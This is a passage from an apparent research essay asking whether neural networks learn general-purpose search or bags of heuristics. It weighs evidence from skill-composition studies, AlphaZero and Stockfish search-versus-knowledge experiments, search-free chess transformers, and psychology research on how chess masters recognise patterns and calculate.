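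The researchers called their task "fairly contrived", but some evidence suggests that language models learn skills in a similar order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters on 91 small tasks throughout training. One simple task was to turn "run" into "running", and a composite version was to turn it into "RUNNING". The models learned copying first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last skills they learned. The order was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and models mostly learned composite tasks after the simpler tasks they combined.

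That similarity appeared only when the researchers counted a task as learned at a fixed level of accuracy. It disappeared when they set the threshold at a fraction of each model's best score. The late arrival of composite tasks is also less surprising than it may seem, since a model that can write "RUNNING" can usually write "running" as well. The parity experiment is better evidence that one skill can help a network learn another, because the researchers could remove the simple puzzles and see the effect.

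*An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) formally requires a model to learn certain simpler skills before it can acquire an advanced one. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) lists prerequisites, frequency and "domino" effects between tasks among the competing explanations for the order in which networks learn skills. If prerequisites matter a great deal, a network's skills are less like a collection of separate rules, because later skills reuse earlier ones. A network could also learn search gradually in this way, if each part was useful before the whole procedure worked.

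### More combinations than any training set contains

A collection of skills would be much more powerful if a network could combine them in new ways. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, argue that models must combine skills this way. They treat text as a collection of short pieces, each requiring a random set of skills to understand, and imagine testing a model's understanding with multiple-choice questions. They take scaling laws as given and work out what follows, without trying to explain how training works.

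Under one well-known scaling law, increasing a model's parameters and data tenfold roughly halves its excess loss. Suppose this reduces the share of pieces of text that the model misunderstands from 10 percent to 5 percent. If we join two pieces together, the larger model makes a mistake in about 10 percent of pairs, which matches the smaller model's error rate on single pieces. Since a pair uses twice as many skills, each tenfold increase in scale should roughly double the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence.

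A model could not have seen most of these combinations in training. With 1,000 skills, there are about 8.25 trillion sets of five. RedPajama, a large public collection of text for training language models, has at most about 50 billion sentences. A model that could handle even a tenth of the sets would have to handle hundreds of billions that never appeared in a collection of that size. But this argument depends on text combining skills at random. In real writing, some combinations are common and others almost never appear, so a model could achieve a low loss while handling only the common ones.

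*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested the idea on the chatbots of the time. The test picks k skills at random from a list of 101, such as metaphor or a particular form of argument, and one of 100 unusual topics, such as sewing or dueling. The model has to write a passage on the topic that shows all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. The researchers themselves took more than seven minutes on average to do this with four skills.

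GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model in 2023, did much better than the others. The table gives the share of tasks on which the best of its three attempts earned full marks. The stricter version of the test leaves out the 17 most common skills and gives no credit for a skill the passage mentions by name. The last column is calculated from Yu and colleagues' upper estimates of how often the remaining skills and topics occur in RedPajama.

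| Skills to combine | Full marks, standard version | Full marks, stricter version | Expected examples of each combination in RedPajama, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | About 23,000 |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | About 330 |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | About 5 |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 0.07 |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | 0.001 |

The training text could contain several examples of each combination of up to four skills, so success on those is not evidence that GPT-4 can produce new combinations. With five skills, at most about 7 percent of the combinations should appear in the training text, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12 percent, so at least two-fifths of its successes would have been new. With six skills, nearly all of its successes would have been new.

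These estimates assume that skills occur independently of one another, which the researchers checked only for pairs. They also use RedPajama as a substitute for GPT-4's training data, which OpenAI has not published. GPT-4 graded its own passages, although the researchers checked samples and found that human graders disagreed considerably with one another. The strict scores drop from 48 to 12 percent between four and five skills, just where the expected number of examples falls below one. This may be because fitting five skills into four sentences is harder, but GPT-4 may also have relied on combinations it had seen.

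Even if a model reliably produced new combinations of skills, that would not show how it finds them. Yu and colleagues describe the writer's task as combing through imaginary situations until one fits all the skills, which is search in the narrow sense. GPT-4 also had a chance to review and improve its first answer, so it could have done some of this search in the text it wrote. Alternatively, all the skills could have influenced its choice of words at the same time, as a bag of heuristics would, without the model ever comparing situations. Skill-Mix grades only the finished passage, which could be the same in either case.

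## Intermediate pictures and what each predicts

A model writing a passage for Skill-Mix could use its skills to propose a few promising situations and then check which one fits best, instead of searching every possible situation or letting all its skills act at once. This is one of several ways a network could combine heuristics with search, and these ways lead to different behavior when a goal or a rule changes.

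### Heuristics that propose moves for a short look-ahead

The best-known combination uses heuristics to pick a few candidate moves, looks a short way ahead from each, and uses more heuristics to evaluate the resulting positions. If every position in a game has 35 legal moves, looking three moves ahead, counting both players' moves, means examining 35³, or 42,875, lines of play. If heuristics narrow each position to three plausible moves, only 3³, or 27, lines remain. A player able to examine 42,875 lines could use these heuristics to look nine moves ahead. Expert chess players also seem to calculate only a few lines.

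However, look-ahead can't find a move that the heuristics never propose. If the three proposals include the best move 95 percent of the time, independently at each turn, the search still contains the best line after three turns 86 percent of the time, but after nine turns only 63 percent of the time.

AlphaZero, with its hand-written tree search and learned heuristics, is the clearest engineered example. At each position s on its way down the tree, the search chooses the move a with the highest value of

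Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a)).

Here Q(s,a) is the average value of the lines beginning with a that the search has tried. P(s,a), called the prior, is the policy network's preference for a before any search. N(s) is the number of times the search has visited the position, N(s,a) is the number of those visits that continued with a, and the constant c sets the weight of everything after the plus sign. As *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) explains, the rule favors moves with high estimated values, high priors and few visits.

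For example, suppose c is 1 and the search has visited a position 100 times. An obvious capture has an average value of 0.50, a prior of 0.80 and 79 visits, so it scores 0.50 + 0.80 × 10/80 = 0.60. A surprising sacrifice has a value of 0.40, a prior of 0.02 and one visit, so it scores 0.40 + 0.02 × 10/2 = 0.50, and the search visits the capture next. If the values stay the same and the capture keeps getting about four-fifths of the visits, the sacrifice gets its second visit only after about 260 visits to the position. But if the first visit to the sacrifice had returned 0.70, the sacrifice would score 0.80 and the search would visit it again immediately.

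The longer AlphaZero searches, the less its choices depend on its policy network and the more they depend on the search. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, showed that AlphaZero's visit counts approximate a compromise between choosing moves with high estimated value (Q) and staying close to the policy network's priors. After N visits to a position with A legal moves, the weight on the priors is c√N / (A + N). With 35 moves and c = 1, this weight falls from 0.074 after 100 visits to 0.010 after 10,000.

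Search has more trouble overcoming the value network's errors, because Q is an average of that network's estimates. In *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, Tamassia and Böhmer (2025) trained AlphaZero agents in a small maze with two walls, one with a gap on the left and one with a gap on the right. They then moved each gap to the opposite side. The tree search could simulate moves in the altered maze, but the value network still gave higher values to squares near the old gaps. Bumping into a wall carried no penalty and left the agent where it was, so the search kept simulating bumps, each of which lowered the estimated value only slightly.

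Standard AlphaZero did not recover in the swapped mazes even with a relatively large search budget, and ignoring the policy network's priors did not fix this. Tamassia and Böhmer then changed the search so that it never revisited a square within one simulated line, kept its tree from one step to the next, and always followed the highest value. This version performed optimally, but when they allowed revisits again, it scored close to zero at every budget they tried. A system can therefore contain a search and still fail when the rules change, so this kind of failure is only weak evidence that a network has no search.

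A new goal can cause similar trouble. If a chess player trained to win now wants to lose as quickly as possible, its look-ahead can correctly compare 27 lines by the new goal, but the heuristics that chose those lines may have left out every losing move. Some skeptics of general-purpose search argue that the result depends mostly on how good the proposed plans are, even if a network compares a million of them instead of ten. A simple calculation supports them. If the quality of the proposed plans is normally distributed, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million only 4.9.

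### Separate searches for separate domains

A network might instead contain many small searches, each built for one domain, such as looking ahead in chess or finding routes on maps. Each could accept different goals within its domain, so the chess routine might search for a way to win a queen as easily as for a checkmate, but it would be useless for planning a trip. A transformer can't easily reuse one routine at several depths, so having separate routines is less wasteful than it would be in a network that could.

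Tests within a single domain can't distinguish this arrangement from general-purpose search. A better test would use problems with the same structure in different domains, such as finding the shortest route through a city and finding the cheapest series of trades that turns one item into another. Researchers could ablate a component used to compare routes and see whether the network also gets worse at planning trades. If it does, and the component is specific to comparing plans, the two tasks probably share a search. Otherwise, they could share something simpler, such as addition.

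### Heuristics that add up to a search

Heuristics might also carry out a search together. According to the heuristics hypothesis, each layer of a network applies many simple functions to the outputs of earlier layers. One function might respond to the name "Michael Jordan" by adding "basketball player" to what later layers receive. A network could still plan, but its planning would consist of functions like this one.

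The grid from the opening example shows how this could work. Suppose a network marks the goal 0, and each layer then finds the unmarked free squares next to a marked one and gives them the next higher number. After seven layers, every free square within seven steps of the goal is marked with its distance, and a program at S only has to step to a neighbor marked 7. Each rule involves only a square and its neighbors, but together the rules perform a breadth-first search, which explores outward one step at a time. The same rules still work if the goal moves or walls are added, as long as the route is short enough. But in a maze that winds back and forth across the same grid, the shortest route can be 16 steps, and no square next to S would be marked after seven layers.

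The essay *Searching for Searching for Search* argues that a network with a fixed number of steps has to approximate any open-ended search with a series of heuristics. It suggests looking for the smaller steps of a search, such as generating, eliminating or comparing options. These would be easier to define than search as a whole, but finding them might not reveal the full algorithm, because different steps can produce the same result. For example, merging two options has the same result as modifying one and eliminating the other.

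The heuristics hypothesis also uses "heuristic" broadly enough to include any simple logical or arithmetic operation. In that sense every algorithm, even A*, consists of heuristics, so the hypothesis is hard to refute. Its more testable claim is that people will be able to understand the pieces that researchers break a network's computation into. The marking rule works on every grid, so it would not count as a heuristic in the narrower sense. A network that used it would not be a bag of heuristics either, because one algorithm unifies its steps. A network could also fall between these cases. For instance, its rules might spread the marks correctly through corridors but make mistakes around unfamiliar arrangements of walls.

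### Search as a fallback

*Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, an essay written at Conjecture, distinguishes two ways of finding good answers. Direct optimization works out an answer for each new situation, as A* does. Amortized optimization learns a mapping from situations to answers, as a policy network does, so the computation spent on learning serves many later uses that each need little. AlphaZero combines the two in the same way on every move, but people switch between them, acting mostly on habit when a task is familiar or they have too much else to think about. They can plan when a task is new and difficult. A network might likewise rely on heuristics and use a general search only when the heuristics fail.

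A network that searches only when its heuristics fail would need a way to detect the failure, such as strong disagreement between two heuristics. If the heuristics all favored the same bad move, the search would not start. In the grid with a dead end at (3,3), the heuristics lead straight into the dead end and run out of moves only there. A fallback search from there would still reach the goal, but in ten moves instead of eight. A detour followed by a sudden improvement would therefore be a sign of fallback search.

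A single forward pass can't take longer over a hard input, so a fallback search doesn't fit well into one. A model that writes out a chain of thought, however, can write more when a problem is unfamiliar. If training penalizes computing time, which Hubinger and colleagues expect to favor heuristics, a network with a fallback search would rarely use it. Researchers who studied the network only on ordinary inputs might then find only heuristics.

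### Whether heuristics and search form a continuum

Because heuristics and search can be combined in so many ways, the difference between them may be one of degree. Researchers debated this in an online discussion of Leela Chess Zero, a chess program whose network appears to look ahead. One participant described a spectrum from a look-up table to brute-force tree search without heuristics, and placed Leela's network far from both ends. On this view, heuristics don't become search at any particular point, because a system stores less knowledge as soon as it moves away from the look-up table.

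A* shows how gradual the change can be. With no estimate of the remaining distance, it may explore almost the whole grid. The better its estimate, the fewer squares it explores. If it stored the exact remaining distance for every square, it could go straight to the goal with almost no search. *Searching for Searching for Search* points out that even a thermostat fits on this spectrum if we describe it as searching over two options, "up" and "down".

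Another participant argued that a network moving from pattern recognition to search during training should reach a point where it replaces much of its stored knowledge with an algorithm. Pattern recognition improves by storing more patterns, whereas a search algorithm needs little stored knowledge. Something like this happens in small networks during grokking, a delayed change from memorized answers to a solution that generalizes, but this participant thought it had not happened in Leela's network. The defender of the continuum agreed that most of Leela's weights probably store knowledge and patterns, and could not think of an experiment for which the two of them would clearly make different predictions.

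A single spectrum conflates two quantities, the amount of knowledge a system stores and the number of alternatives it compares when it acts. AlphaZero has a lot of both, so a system can gain search without losing knowledge. Whether there is a turning point depends on what training rewards. With enough spare capacity and little pressure to be compact, a network could learn to search and keep its old heuristics.

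### Which tests could separate the pictures

Success in a rare situation fits all of these pictures, because a network can succeed by recombining familiar heuristics or by searching. Improvement with extra test-time compute doesn't distinguish them either. A search can use the compute to examine more lines, but a language model that doesn't search can also do better by writing down intermediate results and applying its heuristics to them. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* predicts that amortized systems gain less and less from additional compute, but look-ahead also has diminishing returns. With 35 moves per position, searching one move deeper takes 35 times as much work.

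Deeper problems are more useful if researchers ensure they are as familiar to the network as shallower ones. Otherwise, a network of heuristics might do worse on them only because it has seen fewer examples. Evidence from inside the network is the most direct, but it can still fit several pictures. Jenner and colleagues (2024) found in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela's network represents future moves and uses them. But Erik Jenner told Filan (2024) in episode 38.3 of AXRP that their experiments did not show whether the network compares alternatives or works backward from one desirable move.

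In the table, "No" marks the tests on which the pictures agree.

| Test | Heuristics only | Combinations of heuristics and search | General-purpose search | Do the predictions differ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New goal | Fails unless training covered similar goals | Succeeds if the heuristics still propose useful moves; separate searches fail outside their domains | Succeeds for a wide class of goals | Yes |
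| Altered rules | Keeps acting on the old rules | Adapts if the look-ahead uses the new rules and old heuristics don't mislead it | Makes a new plan under the new rules | Yes, but failure is weak evidence against search |
| Rare situation | Can succeed by recombining familiar heuristics | Can succeed through heuristics or search | Can succeed by searching | No |
| Deeper problem, equally familiar | Depth matters little | Gets worse beyond the reach of the look-ahead or the number of layers | Gets worse when the search needs more steps than the network can run | Only between heuristics alone and the others |
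| Extra test-time compute | Improves if the model can build on its own written steps | Improves | Improves | No |
| Internal structure | Many rules influence the choice without comparing continuations | Comparison of a few proposals, separate searches, a search spread over layers, or one active only on unfamiliar inputs | One search procedure serves many goals and domains | Yes |
| Change during training | Gradual gains as rules accumulate | Gains in one domain at a time, or longer look-ahead as more layers take part | Gains in many domains at about the same time, perhaps followed by a loss of stored knowledge | Yes, unless general search also develops gradually |

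## Evidence from game programs: how knowledge and search trade off

Board games are a good place to measure how far knowledge can replace search, because programmers can change each separately. They can make a chess program look one move deeper without changing how it judges positions, or improve its judgment without searching deeper, and then play the two versions against each other. These experiments use "search" in its narrow sense, and ordinary code outside any network performs it.

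Allen Newell, a founder of AI research, described a trade-off between preparation and deliberation in *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990). Preparation is the knowledge a system stores before a problem arrives, and deliberation is the search it does afterward. Programs of equal strength lie on a downward-sloping curve when stored knowledge is plotted against the number of positions examined per move, because a program that knows more can examine fewer positions and play just as well. Newell put human experts, who remember many patterns, toward the preparation end. Hitech, a chess machine that Hans Berliner and colleagues built at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s, was much closer to the deliberation end.

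Junghanns and Schaeffer (1997), in *Search Versus Knowledge in Game-Playing Programs Revisited*, point out that either perfect knowledge or exhaustive search would be sufficient on its own. Neither is feasible in an interesting game, so real programs use some of each. If knowledge acquired in training can replace nearly all search during play, strong play alone gives little reason to expect search inside a network.

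### Full-width search and the knowledge principle

Claude Shannon described two kinds of chess program in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950). A full-width program examines every legal move to a fixed depth, while a selective program uses knowledge of chess to follow only the promising lines. Shannon preferred selective search because full-width search was too slow. With about 30 legal moves per position, three moves by each side give roughly a billion lines, and a machine that spent a millionth of a second on each would need more than 16 minutes to choose each move.

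But selective programs sometimes discarded important moves. As computers became faster in the 1970s and 1980s, most of the leading chess programs switched to full-width search. A contribution to the *IJCAI 1991 Panel* (1991) on computer chess argued that the link between speed and strength encouraged researchers to pursue short-term projects, such as making a move generator 10 percent faster, instead of long-term work on programs that learn.

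Outside games, many AI researchers expected progress to come from knowledge. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum proposed the "knowledge principle", that a program performs a difficult task well mainly because of what it knows about the task's domain, including its heuristics. This resembles the view that neural networks learn large collections of heuristics, except that Lenat and Feigenbaum expected people to write much of the knowledge by hand.

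### What one more ply is worth

Chess programmers measure search depth in plies, where one ply is a move by one player. In 1982 Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle, then the world computer champion, against versions that searched one ply less. Between three and eight plies, each extra ply added an average of 246 Elo points. A second experiment, with Joe Condon, gave 217 points per ply between four and nine plies. Strength seemed to rise almost linearly with depth, but each ply multiplies the work, so strength grew only with the logarithm of computation.

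Berliner and colleagues ran similar matches in 1990 with Hitech and with Lotech, a version that had less chess knowledge. Searching one ply deeper gained Hitech 195 rating points and Lotech 232, as one would expect if search partly makes up for missing knowledge. But *A New Self-Play Experiment in Computer Chess* (Heinz, 2000) showed that none of these early experiments included enough games to measure the gains reliably. Thompson's matches, for example, had 20 games each. A score of 75 percent over 20 games corresponds to a lead of about 190 points, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 40 to 480.

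In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess*, Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues (1997) tried to explain why chess seemed different from Othello and checkers. In those games, each additional ply helped less than the one before, but in chess the program that searched deeper kept scoring roughly 80 percent. They argued that diminishing returns were hard to see in chess because the programs made so many errors and played such long games against themselves. Heinz doubted that their evidence was strong enough and ran a much larger experiment with Fritz 6, one of the best commercial programs of the time. Versions of Fritz 6 played 14,650 games against versions that searched one ply less. The table shows four of the seven matches.

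| Depths compared, in plies | Deeper version won | Drawn | Deeper version lost | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 5 | 56% | 31% | 13% | 159 |
| 8 and 7 | 49% | 40% | 11% | 137 |
| 10 and 9 | 41% | 48% | 10% | 112 |
| 12 and 11 | 36% | 52% | 12% | 84 |

This was clear evidence of diminishing returns, although Heinz could not say exactly how fast they set in. As depth increased, the deeper version lost about as often but won less and drew more. Some of the decline may therefore come from the tendency of strong chess players to draw, rather than from a weakness of search.

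The value of extra search also depends on a program's knowledge. Guid and Bratko (2007) had three chess programs analyze more than 40,000 positions from grandmaster games. The pattern of diminishing returns from deeper search varied with the quality of the program's evaluation function, so no single figure for Elo points gained per extra ply holds for chess in general.

### From fast programs to learned judgment

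Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could examine about 200 million chess positions per second. In 2018 DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had defeated Stockfish, a conventional chess program, while examining about 60,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 60 million. AlphaZero examined a thousandth as many positions, but the reduction in computation was much smaller because it ran a large neural network on specialized chips for every position, while Stockfish used a quick hand-written formula.

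Stockfish later adopted neural networks too, and version 16.1 removed the hand-written evaluation altogether, according to an announcement on the chess site Lichess. The networks replaced the knowledge that guided Stockfish's search, but the search is still enormous. The networks are small enough to run very fast, and on the best hardware Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second.

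In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, used chess and Go as examples to argue that researchers repeatedly try to build their own understanding of a problem into their programs, but general methods that use growing computing power eventually win. He named two such methods, search and learning. The essay therefore argues against hand-written knowledge but leaves open whether a network should search. A network that learned a million heuristics from data would fit Sutton's lesson as well as Deep Blue's search does.

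### Exchanging training for search

Jones (2021) measured how much training can substitute for search in Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board of hexagons. He trained AlphaZero agents with different amounts of compute, on boards of several sizes, and varied how much tree search they used when they played. Training with ten times as much compute could reduce the test-time compute needed to reach a given strength by a factor of about 15. For example, if an agent needs 3,000 units of compute per move to reach a certain strength, an agent with ten times the training needs about 200, and one with a hundred times the training needs about 13. The reduction stops when there is no more tree search to remove.

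Search deals only with the position on the board, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. Jones gave this difference as an explanation for the exchange. Search might therefore need less computation to improve a single move, but training happens once and search happens on every move. Suppose the original training takes as much computation as a million moves with the larger search. Ten times the training adds computation equal to nine million of those moves and saves fourteen-fifteenths of the computation on each move, so it reduces the total after about 9.6 million moves.

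Jones also found that an agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of its games. He compared this to a toy game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of compute, and the highest number wins. A player with n draws beats a player with m draws with probability n/(n + m), which is the same as an Elo lead of

400 · log₁₀(n/m),

or about 120 points for twice the draws. Nobody in the toy game looks ahead or knows anything, yet its results resemble those in Hex. A smooth relation between compute and strength is therefore poor evidence about how a system chooses its moves.

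Chess endgames allow a more exact comparison, because databases list the correct result for every position with few pieces. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested two Leela Chess Zero networks on three- and four-piece endgames. The weak network came from very early in training, and the strong one was the best of its generation up to May 2021. They counted a move as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The table totals their counts for nine kinds of endgame, with 20.7 million positions in all.

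| Network | Mistakes without tree search | Mistakes with 400 simulations per move |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 2,062,448 (10%) | 171,949 (0.8%) |
| Strong | 47,586 (0.2%) | 714 (0.003%) |

In these endgames, the strong network made far fewer mistakes without search than the weak one made with 400 simulations, so the additional training reduced mistakes more than the search did. But search reduced the strong network's mistakes by a factor of 67, and the weak network's by only 12. Knowledge can therefore substitute for search, but it also helps search correct a larger share of the errors by giving it better judgments to work from.

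A wrong value estimate can also mislead a search. In one endgame, the strong network's policy gave a winning pawn move a slightly higher probability than a king move that only draws, but its value estimate favored the king move. The tree search chose the king move at every simulation count up to 1,600 and settled on the pawn move only after about 2,700 simulations. In another position, it needed about 12,000.

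The network also made different kinds of mistakes with and without search. In endgames with a queen against a rook, the strong network without search made more mistakes at depths (the number of plies to checkmate) that few positions had. With 400 simulations, it made mistakes only at the greater depths. The network apparently had trouble with unusual positions, and the tree search with long wins. Haque and colleagues did not count how often each depth came up in training, so they used its rarity among all legal positions as a proxy.

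Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, counted how often positions occurred in games played by small AlphaZero agents. In Connect Four, the agents' value estimates were less accurate for rarer positions. Yet a conventional search program could solve the rare positions much more easily, because they tended to come late in the game, with fewer moves left to consider. If the networks had estimated values by searching to the end of the game, their estimates should have been more accurate for the rare positions. These networks had only three hidden layers, which left little room for a search, so the result may not hold for larger networks.

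Familiarity with some positions can even make a larger network play worse. In checkers and Oware, a board game played with seeds, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. Neumann and Gros found that many late-game positions come up unusually often in these games. Larger networks judged those positions better but became worse at judging early positions, which mattered more.

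### Strong chess without tree search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to remove tree search from chess play. They had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on each legal move in each position from 10 million human games on Lichess, which produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict these estimates. To play, the system runs the network once for each legal move and chooses the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

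The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 chess puzzles. Solving a puzzle required finding the whole sequence of moves, and only 1.3 percent of the starting positions were in the training data. Memorizing positions can't explain this result, but the network could still have achieved it by recombining heuristics.

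Ruoss and colleagues also held a tournament among programs. Its ratings are on a different scale from those on Lichess.

| System | Tree search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruoss and colleagues' transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
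| Leela, policy network | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish 16, 50 ms per legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The transformer nearly matched AlphaZero with tree search on puzzles, but in the tournament it was 171 points behind that program and 412 points behind the version of Stockfish that supplied its training data. The comparison with AlphaZero and Leela is rough, since those programs learned from self-play and also received the game's earlier moves.

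"Without search" needs qualification, because comparing about 30 moves and taking the best is search in the narrow sense, though only one move deep and outside the network. Choosing a move with a value network also requires rating the position after each possible move. Ruoss and colleagues trained a version that outputs a move in a single forward pass. A small network of this kind solved 65.7 percent of a set of puzzles, compared with 83.3 percent for one that rated every move. They attributed most of the difference to the training data, because rating every move provides many more examples per position.

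The system received only the current position, so it couldn't plan to avoid a draw by repetition. It also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Stockfish's data gave every forced checkmate a 100 percent chance of winning, so a checkmate in three moves scored no higher than a checkmate in five. In one game, a smaller version of the network did not choose the faster checkmate. Such a system also had no memory of its earlier choices, so it could switch from one winning plan to another without completing either.

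To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when the network and Stockfish agreed that all five were almost certain to win. The Lichess results therefore include some help from a search program in won positions. Against other programs on Lichess, the system's rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggested that its rating might be lower against programs than against people because people resign lost games that programs play on, because the two groups' ratings are hard to compare, and because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

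The network also still depends on search, even though it does none during play. It stores the results of searches that Stockfish ran to produce the training data, which took the equivalent of 8,864 days on a single processor, or about 24 years.

### What search still adds in 2026

The strongest chess programs still search. Stockfish won the Top Chess Engine Championship for the twelfth season in a row in early 2026, beating the newcomer Reckless 59 to 41, as reported in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. It had beaten Leela 57.5 to 42.5 in the previous season's final. Stockfish 19, a later release, is up to 44 Elo points stronger than version 18.

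Better knowledge accounts for part of this progress. Stockfish's networks trained on hundreds of billions of positions evaluated by a strong Leela network, so Stockfish now combines what it learned from a larger, slower network with its own very fast search. Improved programs also need less search to play equally well. Stockfish 17 could analyze games at least six times faster than Stockfish 14 with roughly equal quality, though improvements to the search probably contributed too.

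In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, 400 simulations added 440 points to Leela's value network and 566 to its policy network. *Efficient Thinking* (Alsakka, July 2026), a small experiment, suggests that the gains continue well beyond 400 simulations. With a chess network of 3.45 million parameters held fixed, the first 800 simulations of tree search added 286 points, and each doubling from there to 12,800 added between 46 and 64 more, for a total of 519. Training on eight times as much data added about 90 points, and using up to twice as many parameters made no measurable difference. The ratings are uncertain by about 100 points, so the gain from any one doubling is unreliable, but the total is too large to be noise.

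### Inside a network that plays without tree search

Ruoss and colleagues describe their transformer as an approximation of Stockfish's search-based algorithm, but their results support only the weaker claim that it approximates the numbers Stockfish produces. A program can match another's outputs without following the same steps, as the two rules of thumb did when they matched A* on the original grid.

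One of their experiments gives more direct evidence about the network's internal method. They trained small networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. Networks with 2 and 4 layers solved 55 and 41 percent of the puzzles, while those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 80, 81 and 80 percent. Look-ahead that moves one step further at each layer would need many layers, but so would heuristics that build on the outputs of other heuristics. Performance did not improve beyond 16 layers, which is some evidence against a search that gets deeper whenever the network has more layers, though deeper networks can also be harder to train.

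Jenner and colleagues found that a Leela network represents future moves, so a system that does no tree search may still look ahead internally. Researchers could test for this without examining the network's internals by comparing its mistakes on deep and shallow problems that are equally familiar. The puzzles that Ruoss and colleagues used aren't suitable for this comparison, because their difficulty ratings depend on how often people fail to solve them, and people fail on long combinations as well as unfamiliar ones.

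## Evidence from human experts: recognition and calculation

Psychologists have asked a similar question about strong chess players since the 1940s. In their terms, recognition means that a familiar pattern on the board brings a good move or a judgment to mind, which is much like using a heuristic. Calculation means imagining moves and replies and comparing where they lead, which is search in the narrow sense. Experimenters can ask players to think aloud and can limit their thinking time.

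### What masters see in five seconds

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. According to *Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks*, his 22 players ranged from six grandmasters to club players. The grandmasters considered about as many moves as the others and looked at most slightly further ahead, although de Groot had assumed that they could plan unusually long sequences. The players differed in which moves they considered. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) summarized his results by saying that masters quickly find the right moves to examine, while weaker players spend much of their time on bad ones.

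These results come mostly from comparing very good players with good ones. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* explains that most of de Groot's analyses compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are about 600 Elo points above the average player. Later studies that included weaker players found that stronger players search more, although some grandmasters searched less than masters. When Guillermo Campitelli and Fernand Gobet used very complex positions, skill had a large effect on search depth, and players examined up to ten times as many moves as in earlier studies. Campitelli and Gobet concluded that experts rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search more when the position requires it.

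To study recognition, Chase and Simon showed a master, a strong club player and a beginner a chess position for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild it from memory. In positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player 8 and the beginner 4. When the pieces stood on random squares, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and the master's advantage disappeared, so it did not come simply from a better memory.

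Chase and Simon proposed that players remember familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. If short-term memory holds about five items, a master who remembers 20 or more pieces must be storing four or five pieces as one item. They counted pieces that a player put down within two seconds of each other as one chunk. In another test, the master recognized four of nine positions from a puzzle book, but he recalled those hardly better than the rest (83 percent of pieces against 79). His advantage seems to have come from knowing small patterns that recur in many games, which he could combine to recall positions he had never seen.

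Contrary to the earlier result, stronger players do recall random positions slightly better. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) reviewed 13 experiments and found that the strongest group outperformed the weakest in 12 of them. The exception was Chase and Simon's study, which had only one player at each level. Players recall roughly one extra piece for every 400 Elo points in random positions, compared with about five in real ones. Chunks can explain this small advantage, because someone who knows many patterns will sometimes find one in a random arrangement.

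These experiments test memory for patterns, so they do not show how masters choose moves. Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* describes recognition and calculation as working together. A pattern suggests a move, the player imagines the position after it, and patterns in the imagined position suggest the next move. Gobet built a computer model of this process called SEARCH. At roughly grandmaster level, with 150,000 chunks, 23 percent of the moves it searched came from chunks, 62 percent from templates (larger patterns that develop from common chunks) and 15 percent from general rules of thumb. In this model, knowledge makes deeper search easier by suggesting moves, but it also reduces the need for search by providing better evaluations.

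### Taking away the time to calculate

If strong players depend mainly on recognition, they should lose little when they have less time to think. Gobet and Simon's *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996) found that Garry Kasparov played only slightly below his usual rating when he faced four to eight members of a national team at once, with little time to calculate. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, objected that the drop was about 100 points, enough to move him from first to about tenth in the world at the time. Both descriptions are accurate. Kasparov still played better than almost everyone, but a 100-point drop would cut his expected score against an opponent of his usual strength from 50 to 36 percent.

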